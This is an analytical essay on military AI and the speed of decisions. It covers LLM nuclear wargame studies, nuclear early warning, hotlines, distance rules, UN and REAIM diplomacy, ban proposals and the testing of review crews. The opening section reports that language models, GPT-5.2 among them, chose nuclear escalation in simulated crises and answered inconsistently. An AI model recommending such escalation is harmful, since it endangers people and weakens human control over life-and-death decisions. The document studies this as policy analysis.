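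In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The deadline was a final turn after which a losing side could not recover. It did not give the model less time to think, so the result doesn't show how time pressure affects decisions. It suggests that a side facing certain defeat may gamble, which could happen in a slow war as well as a fast one. Payne also used different scenarios for the two kinds of game, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

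The simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. Only the side that had made the choice knew this. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times when an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. The opponent saw the attack but could not tell whether it was deliberate, which is the same difficulty a government has when it detects a stray drone.

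Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 questions and asked each model every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

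The models were often inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues do not treat this difference as bias, because countries have different nuclear policies.

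The two studies' rates of nuclear use differ widely, partly because they count different things. Payne counts games that include at least one nuclear attack, and the average game lasted about 16 turns. A model with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap may come from playing against an opponent that also escalates.

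Neither study tested a real command system. Jensen and colleagues offered fixed options that did not include consulting allies or asking for more information, and they had no human answers for comparison. Payne's models made every decision, with no staff to object. The results are a good reason not to rely on one answer from a language model in a crisis, but they don't show how fast two armed forces would escalate, because neither study was timed.

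### Nuclear warning

In a nuclear attack, much of the short time before impact is spent on tasks other than deciding. Suppose a missile will land in 30 minutes and any retaliation must launch before then. Detecting and assessing the missile takes five minutes, reaching the leader takes another five, and carrying out a launch order takes ten. That leaves the leader ten minutes to decide. Software that cut detection and assessment to two minutes would raise this to 13, as long as nobody needed the extra three to check the software.

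A state can give its leader far more time to decide by making sure that enough of its missiles would survive an attack, perhaps by putting them on submarines. The leader then does not have to launch before impact and can find out whether the warning was real. Reliable communications with those submarines may therefore add more decision time than faster warning software.

The best-known false alarm occurred on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust.

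Petrov did not control any missiles, and Soviet leaders might have rejected the warning anyway. But the case shows that an independent check can catch a false alarm in a few minutes. Software can compare satellite and radar data quickly. It would be harder to build software that flags a warning as doubtful because the attack would make no strategic sense, since developers have no examples of real nuclear attacks to learn from. Supporters of AI could reply that a modern image-recognition model might have recognised the sunlight, and that a more obedient officer might have passed the warning on.

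On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such statement between the two countries. Like other such pledges, it is a political commitment without agreed definitions or enforcement. Biden left office two months later, but in August 2026 Jensen and colleagues still counted both countries among the seven nuclear-armed states that have made such a pledge in some form. The other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea, have not. In the United States, the Senate committee's defence bill would put a similar limit into law.

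The pledge covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind it. As a separate RAND paper points out, an AI could advise people on escalation without being connected to the launchers. A leader might personally order an attack because of a false warning from software and still comply with the pledge.

The same paper describes Status-6, a Russian design for a nuclear-armed underwater drone. It would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour and evade defences by itself, because communicating under water is difficult. A 6,000-kilometre journey would take 60 hours. A person would decide to launch it but might be unable to recall it if the crisis ended on the second day.

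### Hotlines and advance notice

Rival states have used confidence-building measures to manage similar fears before. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas's study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), traces the history of these measures. The first such agreement between Washington and Moscow set up the hotline of 1963, a telegraph link that their leaders used during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

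A hotline gives leaders a second source of information. If a state's drone crosses a border, that state can explain that the drone malfunctioned and describe its route home. But if the message takes five minutes to write, translate and deliver, systems that respond every two seconds could exchange 150 responses before anyone reads it. Hotlines therefore need an accompanying rule requiring forces to hold fire while leaders talk.

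A crisis hotline also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. States could agree in advance that a duty officer will always reply to messages about uncrewed systems, even if ministers refuse to talk.

Advance notice of military exercises can help before a crisis begins. If a state announces on Monday that 200 drones will exercise near the border on Friday, its neighbour's analysts have four days to prepare and are less likely to mistake the launch for an attack. Thirty-five states agreed in 1975 to notify each other of major military activities in Europe. Later agreements added inspections and limits, including one in place by 1999 on how often European states could hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks.

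Limits based on troops and tanks would not cover many changes in AI. A software update could let 1,000 drones attack without human approval, without any troops moving. States could instead notify each other of how many uncrewed systems they have near a border and whether those systems may fire without a person's decision. Marijan also wants states to share information about decision speeds, limits on autonomy and operator training. A neighbour that knows a drone unit must wait for human approval has less reason to attack it first.

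### Rules for encounters and marking

In the 1960s, US and Soviet warships often harassed each other at close range, and in 1967 the US destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet ships in two days. The two navies responded with the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. It required ships to stay well clear of each other, signal their intentions and avoid simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side. Each navy also had to give notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could build.

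Uncrewed systems need similar rules, and the old ones do not fully cover them. The 1972 text defines aircraft as "manned" craft, so it leaves out drones. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a comparable agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. Its rules could set a minimum distance, which directly increases decision time:

time before contact = distance ÷ closing speed

Rival states could agree that their drones must react to each other at a greater distance, which would leave more time to prevent a clash. Two drones approaching each other at a combined 100 metres a second have 50 seconds before they meet if they react at a distance of five kilometres, and five minutes if they react at 30 kilometres. The agreement could also forbid drones to aim missile-guidance radar at each other, since software may treat this as the start of an attack.

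Distance rules are harder to follow in a narrow strait, or where both states claim the same water. They also do little to stop a state that wants an incident. Still, the 1972 agreement shows that rivals can accept rules of behaviour while continuing to compete. Such rules could let both sides keep developing drones.

Marking uncrewed vessels could support these rules. A light or radio signal could show that a vessel has no crew, and perhaps whether it may fire by itself. A captain who knows that nobody is on board has less reason to fear an ambush, and losing or damaging the drone creates less pressure to retaliate because nobody was killed. However, an opponent might be more willing to attack an uncrewed vessel for the same reason. A state could also fake the signal or turn it off to hide the vessel. Marking is therefore more useful for routine peacetime patrols than after fighting has begun.

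### Reporting incidents and sharing tests

Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that states voluntarily adapt the Vienna Document's methods to military AI. The document is a political agreement among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and it does not cover military AI. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, states are unlikely to update it soon. States outside the OSCE could also copy its methods.

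One provision asks a state whose forces are involved in a dangerous incident to provide information, and lets affected states ask for an explanation. Each state has a contact point for these exchanges. If a drone's navigation failed, the contact point could quickly explain the fault and confirm that the flight was not an attack, reducing the need for an immediate response. States could then record the location, type of system and type of failure in a shared database. Over time, these records would help engineers prevent similar failures and show officers that such accidents really occur.

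A government might call a deliberate drone intrusion an accident. Its neighbour could test this claim by checking whether the drone left at once and whether troops moved in behind it. After five reported malfunctions along the same stretch of border, the neighbour would have good reason to stop believing the explanation.

The Vienna Document also shows the limits of such measures. In February 2022, Ukraine used it to ask Russia to explain the forces massing near Ukraine's border. Russia did not answer and invaded later that month. A request for information cannot stop a government that has decided to attack, but a failure to answer can be a warning.

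Rival states could agree on how to test whether drones misidentify civilian aircraft or fail to recognise an order to stop, without exchanging code. If each side knows that the other tests for these failures, it has better grounds to treat an isolated error as a mistake rather than a deliberate act. The tests could also catch faults before a crisis. But commanders may rely more on better-tested systems and use them faster, just as better data can speed up targeting.

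Declarations of human control can reduce the fear of an automatic attack. A state that believes its rival needs ten minutes to authorise a strike may feel able to spend some of that time checking a warning. However, Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. A government that wants to frighten its opponent may therefore prefer not to promise human control.

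### Which measures would states accept?

In May 2024, UNIDIR asked officials from a diverse group of countries to rate possible measures from 1 to 4 on acceptability (political feasibility) and impact (expected benefit). Puscas reports the average ratings.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice in testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
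| Hold unofficial exchanges between experts | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree principles for specific high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Officials rated agreed principles for high-risk uses highest for impact, but found them less acceptable than talks or publishing a strategy. The differences are small, and officials from other countries might have answered differently. Regular military talks look like the best place to start because they score well on both impact and acceptability. Officers could use them to work through the stray-drone case and agree who calls whom and how long each side holds fire.

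Unofficial talks can help rival states work out ways to prevent escalation when their governments are barely speaking. UNIDIR (2026) mentions one such dialogue on AI and international security, between Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington. Participants can explore ideas without committing their governments, so their proposals cannot change how military systems behave until officials adopt them.

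Other disputes can also hinder agreement. According to Marijan, Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, called for trust-building on AI in March 2025 while criticising US pressure on allies not to sell China advanced chips. If Beijing ties progress on hotlines to chip exports, even a simple and useful measure could be delayed for years. Puscas observes that limits on military behaviour have been more common in bilateral and regional agreements than in worldwide ones, so a narrow US-Chinese arrangement may be easier to reach than a worldwide code.

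The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) reports that crisis lines and launch notices still reduce the risk of miscalculation, even though relations have worsened. It distinguishes trust, which often requires long political effort, from confidence, which rivals can build while they distrust each other. But it also reports that participation tends to fall when measures stand alone, and that measures tied to a larger agreement weaken if that agreement collapses.

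### When does restraint pay?

A simple game shows when such measures can work. Two states each choose between restraint (waiting for a person before firing) and racing (letting software fire at once). Each cell gives the first state's payoff, and higher numbers are better. The second state faces the same choices and payoffs.

| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
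| Race | 3 | 2 |

Joint restraint is best for both, but a state that restrains alone does worst. Let *p* be the probability that the other state restrains. The expected payoffs are:

restraint = 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Restraint has at least as high an expected payoff as racing when 4p ≥ p + 2, or p ≥ 2/3, where p is a state's estimate of the chance that its rival will show restraint. A state that puts this chance at 50 per cent will therefore race, even though it would prefer joint restraint. Its rival may reason the same way, and both then get a payoff of 2 instead of 4. Reassurance can help by raising each state's estimate above two-thirds.

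Whether a gesture is enough depends on how easily a racing state could make it too. Suppose a state thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is restrained rather than racing, and the rival then invites foreign officers to a drone exercise. If restrained states send such invitations 90 per cent of the time and racing states 80 per cent, the estimate rises only to about 53 per cent. If racing states send them only 40 per cent of the time, because observers might expose them, it rises to about 69 per cent, which is just enough.

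A state can also reduce the harm it suffers if it trusts a rival wrongly. If better shelters for its aircraft raise the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1, restraint is worth 3p + 1, and the threshold falls from two-thirds to one-half. In the nuclear case, missiles that can survive an attack have a similar effect, because a leader who waits can still respond.

If racing alone has a payoff of 5, the expected payoff from racing becomes 5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 2, where p is the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is then at least as good as racing only if 4p ≥ 3p + 2, or p ≥ 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining, so reassurance cannot help and might even encourage it to race.

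Governments would then need to change the payoffs. If they face the same choice repeatedly, a state that races gains one point the first time but loses two points each time afterwards if the other state stops restraining itself. A government that cares about the future may therefore decide not to race. But this works only if its rival can detect racing, and a single surprise attack might make detection irrelevant.

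Much of the dispute about military speed is over whether a state gains more from racing while its rival holds back or from restraint by both. If Hill and Gerras are right that a slower force loses, racing alone is better, at least in a major war. For nuclear warning, joint restraint seems better, because an automatic response to a false alarm could destroy both countries. The same is probably true of peacetime patrols, since neither side gains much from an accidental battle. A state might sensibly keep fast missile defences on its ships while making its patrol drones hold fire.

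### Can anyone verify software?

Both games depend on each side knowing what the other does. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not whether a drone needs a person's approval to fire. Two drones that look identical may have different settings, and an operator can change those settings after inspectors leave. Miotto adds that states are unlikely to reveal the limits of their best systems to an enemy, and that even experts are unsure how to test whether AI will behave as intended.

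Miotto proposes paying more attention to hardware and the reasons for deploying it. A state could demonstrate how AI steers an armoured vehicle without revealing the code or training data. When a drone appears near a border, the neighbouring state may care more about why it is there than about how well its software works. This is persuasive for surveillance drones, but with armed drones the neighbour needs to know whether the software is set to allow firing, and a demonstration on a test range cannot show which setting the state will use in a crisis.

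A digital fingerprint could help rival states check that a drone still runs the software they tested together. After the test, the drone's owner would hand over a short code calculated from the software. Altered software would produce a different code, so inspectors could later pick a drone at random and compare fingerprints without reading the program. But they would need access to a military drone, and the owner could load different software the next day. The same program could also behave differently in new conditions.

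Many useful measures do not require anyone to inspect software. Radar can show whether a drone stayed 30 kilometres away. A neighbour can tell whether an exercise began on the announced day, whether the duty officer answered and whether a drone turned back after a warning. These observations can't prove what the software would do in a war, but they let each side notice when the other's behaviour changes.

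Cybersecurity provides a precedent. As with military AI, states have reasons to hide their cyber weapons and difficulty inspecting those of others, but between 2013 and 2016 OSCE members adopted 16 voluntary measures, including sharing information about their policies and reporting vulnerabilities. Research that Miotto cites suggests that rivals may share their cyber doctrines but will probably refuse to let each other observe cyber exercises.

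However, voluntary reports can be poor. Puscas describes the forms that states submit under the Biological Weapons Convention as scant and inconsistent. Some states lack trained staff, but unwillingness is the larger problem. Honest mistakes can also look like deception when a report contradicts public information.

States can reduce this problem by choosing measures that still help if a rival cheats. A hotline message about a drone can be useful even if the receiver doubts it, because the receiver can compare it with what the drone does next. A rule to hold fire for ten minutes is riskier, since a cheating opponent could use those minutes to attack. A state might therefore apply the rule to a single unarmed drone but exempt incoming missiles, and end the pause if a second attack begins.

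## What have governments agreed, and would a halt or a ban do more?

Hotlines, distance rules and advance notice can slow a crisis only if governments adopt them. So far no treaty deals specifically with military AI, and governments have mostly signed general statements or agreed to keep talking. None of the results below is legally binding.

| Result | Who backed it or took part | Who stayed out or objected | What it contains on speed |
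|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | The United States and more than 50 other states | China and Russia | Training against automation bias, but no review time |
| UN resolution 79/239, December 2024 | A large majority, including the United States | Russia and North Korea | A request for a report, which listed shorter decision time as a danger |
| UN resolution 80/58, December 2025 | 167 states, including China | Five states, including the United States, Russia and Israel | A decision to hold talks on that report |
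| REAIM "Pathways to Action", February 2026 | 45 states, including the United Kingdom | The United States and China | "More timely" decisions, as a benefit |
| Informal exchanges in Geneva, June 2026 | States, researchers and companies | The United States | Warnings from many participants about lost time for judgement |
| Decision on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | The 128 parties to a UN weapons convention | Russia and the United States resisted binding rules | No limit on pace, only a plan to draft rules |

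### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published the final text that November. States that endorse it agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, that lawyers should review new weapons and that developers should test systems for well-defined purposes. They also agree that people who use or approve AI should be trained well enough to understand its limits and guard against automation bias. The declaration sets no minimum time for human review, so a well-trained reviewer with 14 seconds per target would still satisfy it.

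The February version also committed states to keep humans involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, but the final text omits this commitment. It could have covered early-warning software, which later pledges about the nuclear decision itself do not cover. The United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, according to *AI in the Military Domain*, a Just Security article by Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

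The Netherlands and South Korea lead a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, traces the summits' declining support. More than 50 states endorsed the document from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed the document, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45.

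The A Coruña document was the first from REAIM without the support of either the United States or China. RSIS says both countries endorsed the first REAIM document, but the Reuters report does not include China among the supporters of either earlier agreement. The organisers have not invited Russia since its invasion of Ukraine. Several delegates in A Coruña blamed tension between the United States and its European allies for some countries' reluctance to support the document, according to Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*.

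Signatories of REAIM's A Coruña document, "Pathways to Action", agree that decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it. The document also lists fatigue among the factors that should determine how closely people are involved, which a government could take as a reason to limit a tired reviewer's workload. But it gives no figure for that workload and doesn't commit states to measuring it. It also invites states to consider crisis-communication arrangements, which could include the hotlines that rivals would need after an accident.

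An expert commission set up by the first summit had recommended more, including a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS was not surprised that the final document left this out, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

### Military AI at the United Nations

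In Resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly instructed the Secretary-General to collect views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that 31 member states replied, compared with 73 that had sent views on autonomous weapons a year earlier. They take this as a sign that states have less developed positions on military AI more broadly.

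Guterres published the results in June 2025. States listed greater speed among the main benefits of military AI and less time for targeting decisions among the main dangers. Guterres recommended a dedicated process for military AI, and resolution 80/58 scheduled three days of talks, a small step towards one.

The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution but opposed this one. Its delegation warned of a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The delegation was objecting to what the three-day meeting might lead to.

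UN members discussed military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that many participants warned that faster combat decisions leave less time for informed human judgement. Participants considered responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026) reports that thirteen sessions produced no consensus on what should happen next, beyond further discussion.

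Most states wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured a working group open to every country. China supported a new process, while Russia insisted that any such process work by consensus. Vestner and Cleobury suggest that the United States and Russia might agree to take part under a consensus rule, because each could block an outcome it disliked. The rule would also let either country veto a limit on decision speed.

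The UN General Assembly has gone furthest on nuclear weapons. In 2025 it demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. The vote was 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Britain, France and the United States voted against, although all three have affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The demand covers more than that decision, and they may also have objected to other wording in the resolution.

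### The talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for longer, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and mines. They have agreed that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for their use. In 2023 the convention's expert group also agreed that states must, when necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Commanders would set these limits in advance, and tight enough limits could slow a weapon down.

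Support has grown for a two-tier treaty or other agreement that would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law and regulate the rest. States still disagree about which weapons belong in each tier. Many back the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC think the law already implies this requirement, while the United States regards it as guidance.

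States disagree about whether the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore would define it as a weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. Most other states, including Britain, think that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues explain that the dispute is partly about how many weapons a future agreement would cover. Under the narrower definition, which includes "identify", a state might argue that its drone is exempt because a separate program identified the targets.

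Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules. About 100 countries wanted those rules to be legally binding, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced diplomats to cancel some formal meetings, and they spent the last night arguing over a few words.

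Early on 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the outcome text quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference's Swiss chair said this meant they would start drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). States have not settled whether the instrument will be legally binding. Two more years of work could produce a treaty, a political declaration or nothing, because any of the 128 parties can still block the result.

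Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to consider negotiating elsewhere. Governments did this for the treaties that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Moving the talks removed the veto, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

The most recent proposal came on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

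Burnham is mainly concerned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. The announcement does not mention weapons, armed forces or the time a person needs to make a decision, and no other government has yet agreed to the compact. The compact could still affect targeting indirectly, because armed forces use some of the same models as civilians. If a developer had to report that a model fails to follow instructions under certain conditions, a military customer would learn about the fault too.

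The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, and working through it avoids the American objection to UN control. But Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, points out that Britain needs the support of both Washington and Beijing. Britain would also have to raise military use explicitly if it wanted the compact to cover targeting.

### The case for a halt or a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that diplomacy is too slow. The A Coruña summit ended on 5 February 2026, and 23 days later the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in one day. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, complained in November that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, describe Washington and Beijing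 as increasingly detached from the REAIM talks.

Voluntary commitments can also weaken when governments or companies compete. The United States led the Political Declaration and then suspended its work on it. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. OpenAI's national security chief defended the new agreement by saying its models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* observes that the dispute has helped start-ups that want to put AI on weapons. A ban would apply to every supplier in a country, so a careful company would not lose its contract to a less careful one.

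Others object to delegating the decision to kill, however well the machine performs. "Humans must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions," Guterres told the Security Council in 2025. On this view, even a machine that never mistakes a civilian for a soldier should not choose whom to kill, because nobody has weighed that person's life. Better data or a longer review before launch would not answer this objection if the weapon still chose whom to kill.

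These critics rarely propose stopping all military AI. Most would ban some autonomous weapons and leave targeting software largely alone.

| Who | What they would stop | What they would leave |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Unpredictable autonomous weapons, and any that target people | Other autonomous weapons, with limits on targets, area, duration and scale |
| Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups | Weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, and any that target people | Other autonomous weapons, under binding rules |
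| Guterres | Lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law | Other autonomous weapons, under regulation |
| The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter | Offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Defensive systems and other military AI |
| The broadest option at the June exchanges | AI in targeting systems | Other uses, such as supply planning |

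### The case against

Much of the technology comes from civilian work. In the US Air Force's planning experiments, company programmers built AI tools for battle planning in about two weeks. If a government halted military development for a year, a force with access to civilian models could build a similar tool within weeks of the halt ending. To prevent this, the halt would also have to cover civilian research, including work on the models that hospitals and delivery companies use.

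A narrower ban avoids this problem. In 1995, the parties to the same weapons convention agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The ban did not cover surgical lasers or rangefinders, and the United States, Russia and China joined it. Targeting software would probably be harder to ban. An inspector can often recognise a blinding weapon from its design, but targeting software looks much like other software. Commanders also consider it extremely useful, whereas armies had other ways to disable soldiers without blinding lasers.

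Cheating would also be hard to detect. Rivals already struggle to verify whether a drone needs human approval to fire, and a halt to development would require them to find programmers working in an ordinary office. Violations of a ban on use would leave more evidence. Investigators could examine a captured drone, intercepted orders or a force's own logs, but usually only after an attack. Such evidence could help punish a violation, but it would not reassure a government that fears a surprise attack.

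Fear of falling behind makes governments less willing to take that risk. The Free Press Journal report describes a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. Assurances can still help where both sides prefer joint restraint, as both probably do with nuclear warning.

A binding treaty does not remove this fear. More than 160 states joined the 1997 mine ban, and members destroyed millions of stored mines. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Competition can therefore erode both bans and voluntary pledges. Leaving a ban takes longer and does more political damage than dropping a pledge, which may be enough to keep states in the ban during peacetime.

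Opponents also say that AI can save lives. It can shoot down missiles that are too fast for a person to stop, and states told Guterres that it could improve precision and protect civilians. The argument is strong for missile defence, where a ship may otherwise be destroyed, but there is no good public evidence that faster targeting has made civilians safer.

A halt would not necessarily have saved the school in Minab, because the old database entry would still have labelled it as military. Without Maven, US forces would probably have struck fewer targets on the first day, and the school might not have been among them. But a broad halt could also have stopped work on software that checks targets against a list of schools.

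### The Pentagon's argument for speed

The clearest official case for moving fast is the AI Acceleration Strategy, which Hegseth issued in January 2026. The strategy treats military AI as a race that the fastest adopter will win. It instructs the department to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not do quite what people intend. The same document contains the order to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts.

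Hegseth chose seven projects to set the pace. One, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Another is meant to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into new capabilities in hours instead of years. The Pentagon also wants to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and a board can waive internal requirements that slow projects down.

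The strategy makes a persuasive case against some delays. If a better model can spot a school that an older one misses, waiting two years for paperwork could get people killed. An enemy that updates its drones every week will also find weaknesses in defences that never change.

But much of the strategy concerns how quickly the military adopts software, rather than how quickly an officer must approve a strike. A force could install a new model within 30 days and still give each reviewer 20 minutes per target, while a force with software from 2020 could give them 20 seconds. The risk of falling behind a rival is therefore a better argument for fast procurement than for fast decisions, except when an attack leaves no time to wait.

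The comparison of risks is also hard to test because Hegseth does not say how often an imperfectly aligned system might recommend a bad target, or how many battles a slower force would lose. Releasing a program early and correcting it later may be sensible if it schedules aircraft repairs, but if it nominates people for attack, its first errors may kill people, and the force may not learn about them for weeks.

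### Would a weapons ban reach decision-support systems?

A ban on autonomous weapons, as diplomats now define them, would probably miss most decision-support systems, because it would cover only weapons that attack without human intervention. If a program nominates 1,000 buildings and an officer approves each one, every approval counts as human intervention.

A ban on autonomous weapons might even encourage hurried approval. A force whose drones can attack on their own could comply by adding a button and an operator who presses it every five seconds. The operator could approve 720 attacks an hour, and on paper the drones would no longer be autonomous weapons. Pearson's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* describes military AI that already proposes or executes strikes in seconds with limited human oversight. A treaty that covered only the execution of strikes would not change how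 AI proposes them.

States could close this gap by counting approval as human intervention only if the person had enough time and information to judge the target and the authority to reject it. The ban could then cover a process with 20-second checks, even if a person took part in every decision. Armed forces would have to keep records of review times and show that their reviewers catch errors planted to test them.

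The United States and Russia would probably resist such a definition, because they oppose even much narrower binding rules. The definition would also need an exemption for missile defence, and governments would have to decide how much time is enough for each kind of target.

The ban on AI in targeting that participants discussed in June would cover these systems directly, but it could also stop useful checks. Software that warns of a nearby hospital or estimates how far a blast will spread is also part of targeting. A better-drafted ban would distinguish software that adds a target to the list from software that can only delay or remove one. Forces could then keep fast checks without letting a machine increase the number of people or buildings they attack.

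### Bans on particular uses

A ban on a specific use of AI is easier to define than a ban on AI itself, and it lets the technology keep developing for other purposes. Nuclear launch is the obvious place to start, since seven nuclear-armed states have already pledged some form of human control. They could turn those pledges into a treaty that defines the launch decision and requires an independent check of any warning from software. The treaty would be hard to verify, but leaders gain little from letting a machine start a nuclear war by mistake, so they may be less tempted to cheat than they would be with drones.

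A ban could also cover software that nominates individual people for attack from patterns in their data. It would stop programs like Lavender, as Israeli officers described it, but let forces keep tools that match aircraft to targets or plan fuel deliveries. A government might avoid the ban by describing its software differently. The IDF calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, so it would probably say that the ban did not apply.

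It might therefore be better to regulate the attack than the software. A rule could forbid forces to attack a person flagged by software unless an analyst had confirmed the person's status from evidence the software had not used. If Lavender flagged someone because of phone records, the analyst would need something else, such as a reliable witness or recent footage. A force could not avoid the rule by calling the program a database. The rule would slow targeting considerably when a force has little other evidence, but those are also the cases where mistakes are most likely.

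States without large AI industries could apply similar limits when they buy. In *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, Arguello recommends that governments examine suppliers before signing contracts, make sure they can audit systems and decide which uses are unacceptable. They could then refuse software that does not show its sources or record how long people spend on each target. One small country has little influence over a supplier, but 20 using the same contract terms might have enough.

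### A pause until systems pass tests

Governments could also let development continue but bar the use of a system until it passes agreed tests. The signatories of "Pathways to Action" support certification in proportion to risk and want forces to link each system to the specific uses they have tested it for. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires tests, but it mostly does not cover separate targeting software.

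For a decision-support system, evaluators would have to test the crew too, by planting errors among a wartime load of recommendations. Suppose they want to be 95 per cent confident that the crew misses fewer than a fraction *m* of errors. If the crew catches every planted error, the number *n* that they need is the smallest whole number for which:

(1 − m)^n ≤ 0.05

To show that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of errors, the crew must catch 59 planted errors without a miss. To show that it misses fewer than 1 per cent, it must catch 299. A unit with 20 reviewers that checks 720 targets a day, 36 of them planted errors, would reach 59 in two days and 299 in nine. If the crew missed one, the 5 per cent test would need 93 planted errors in total, which would take three days.

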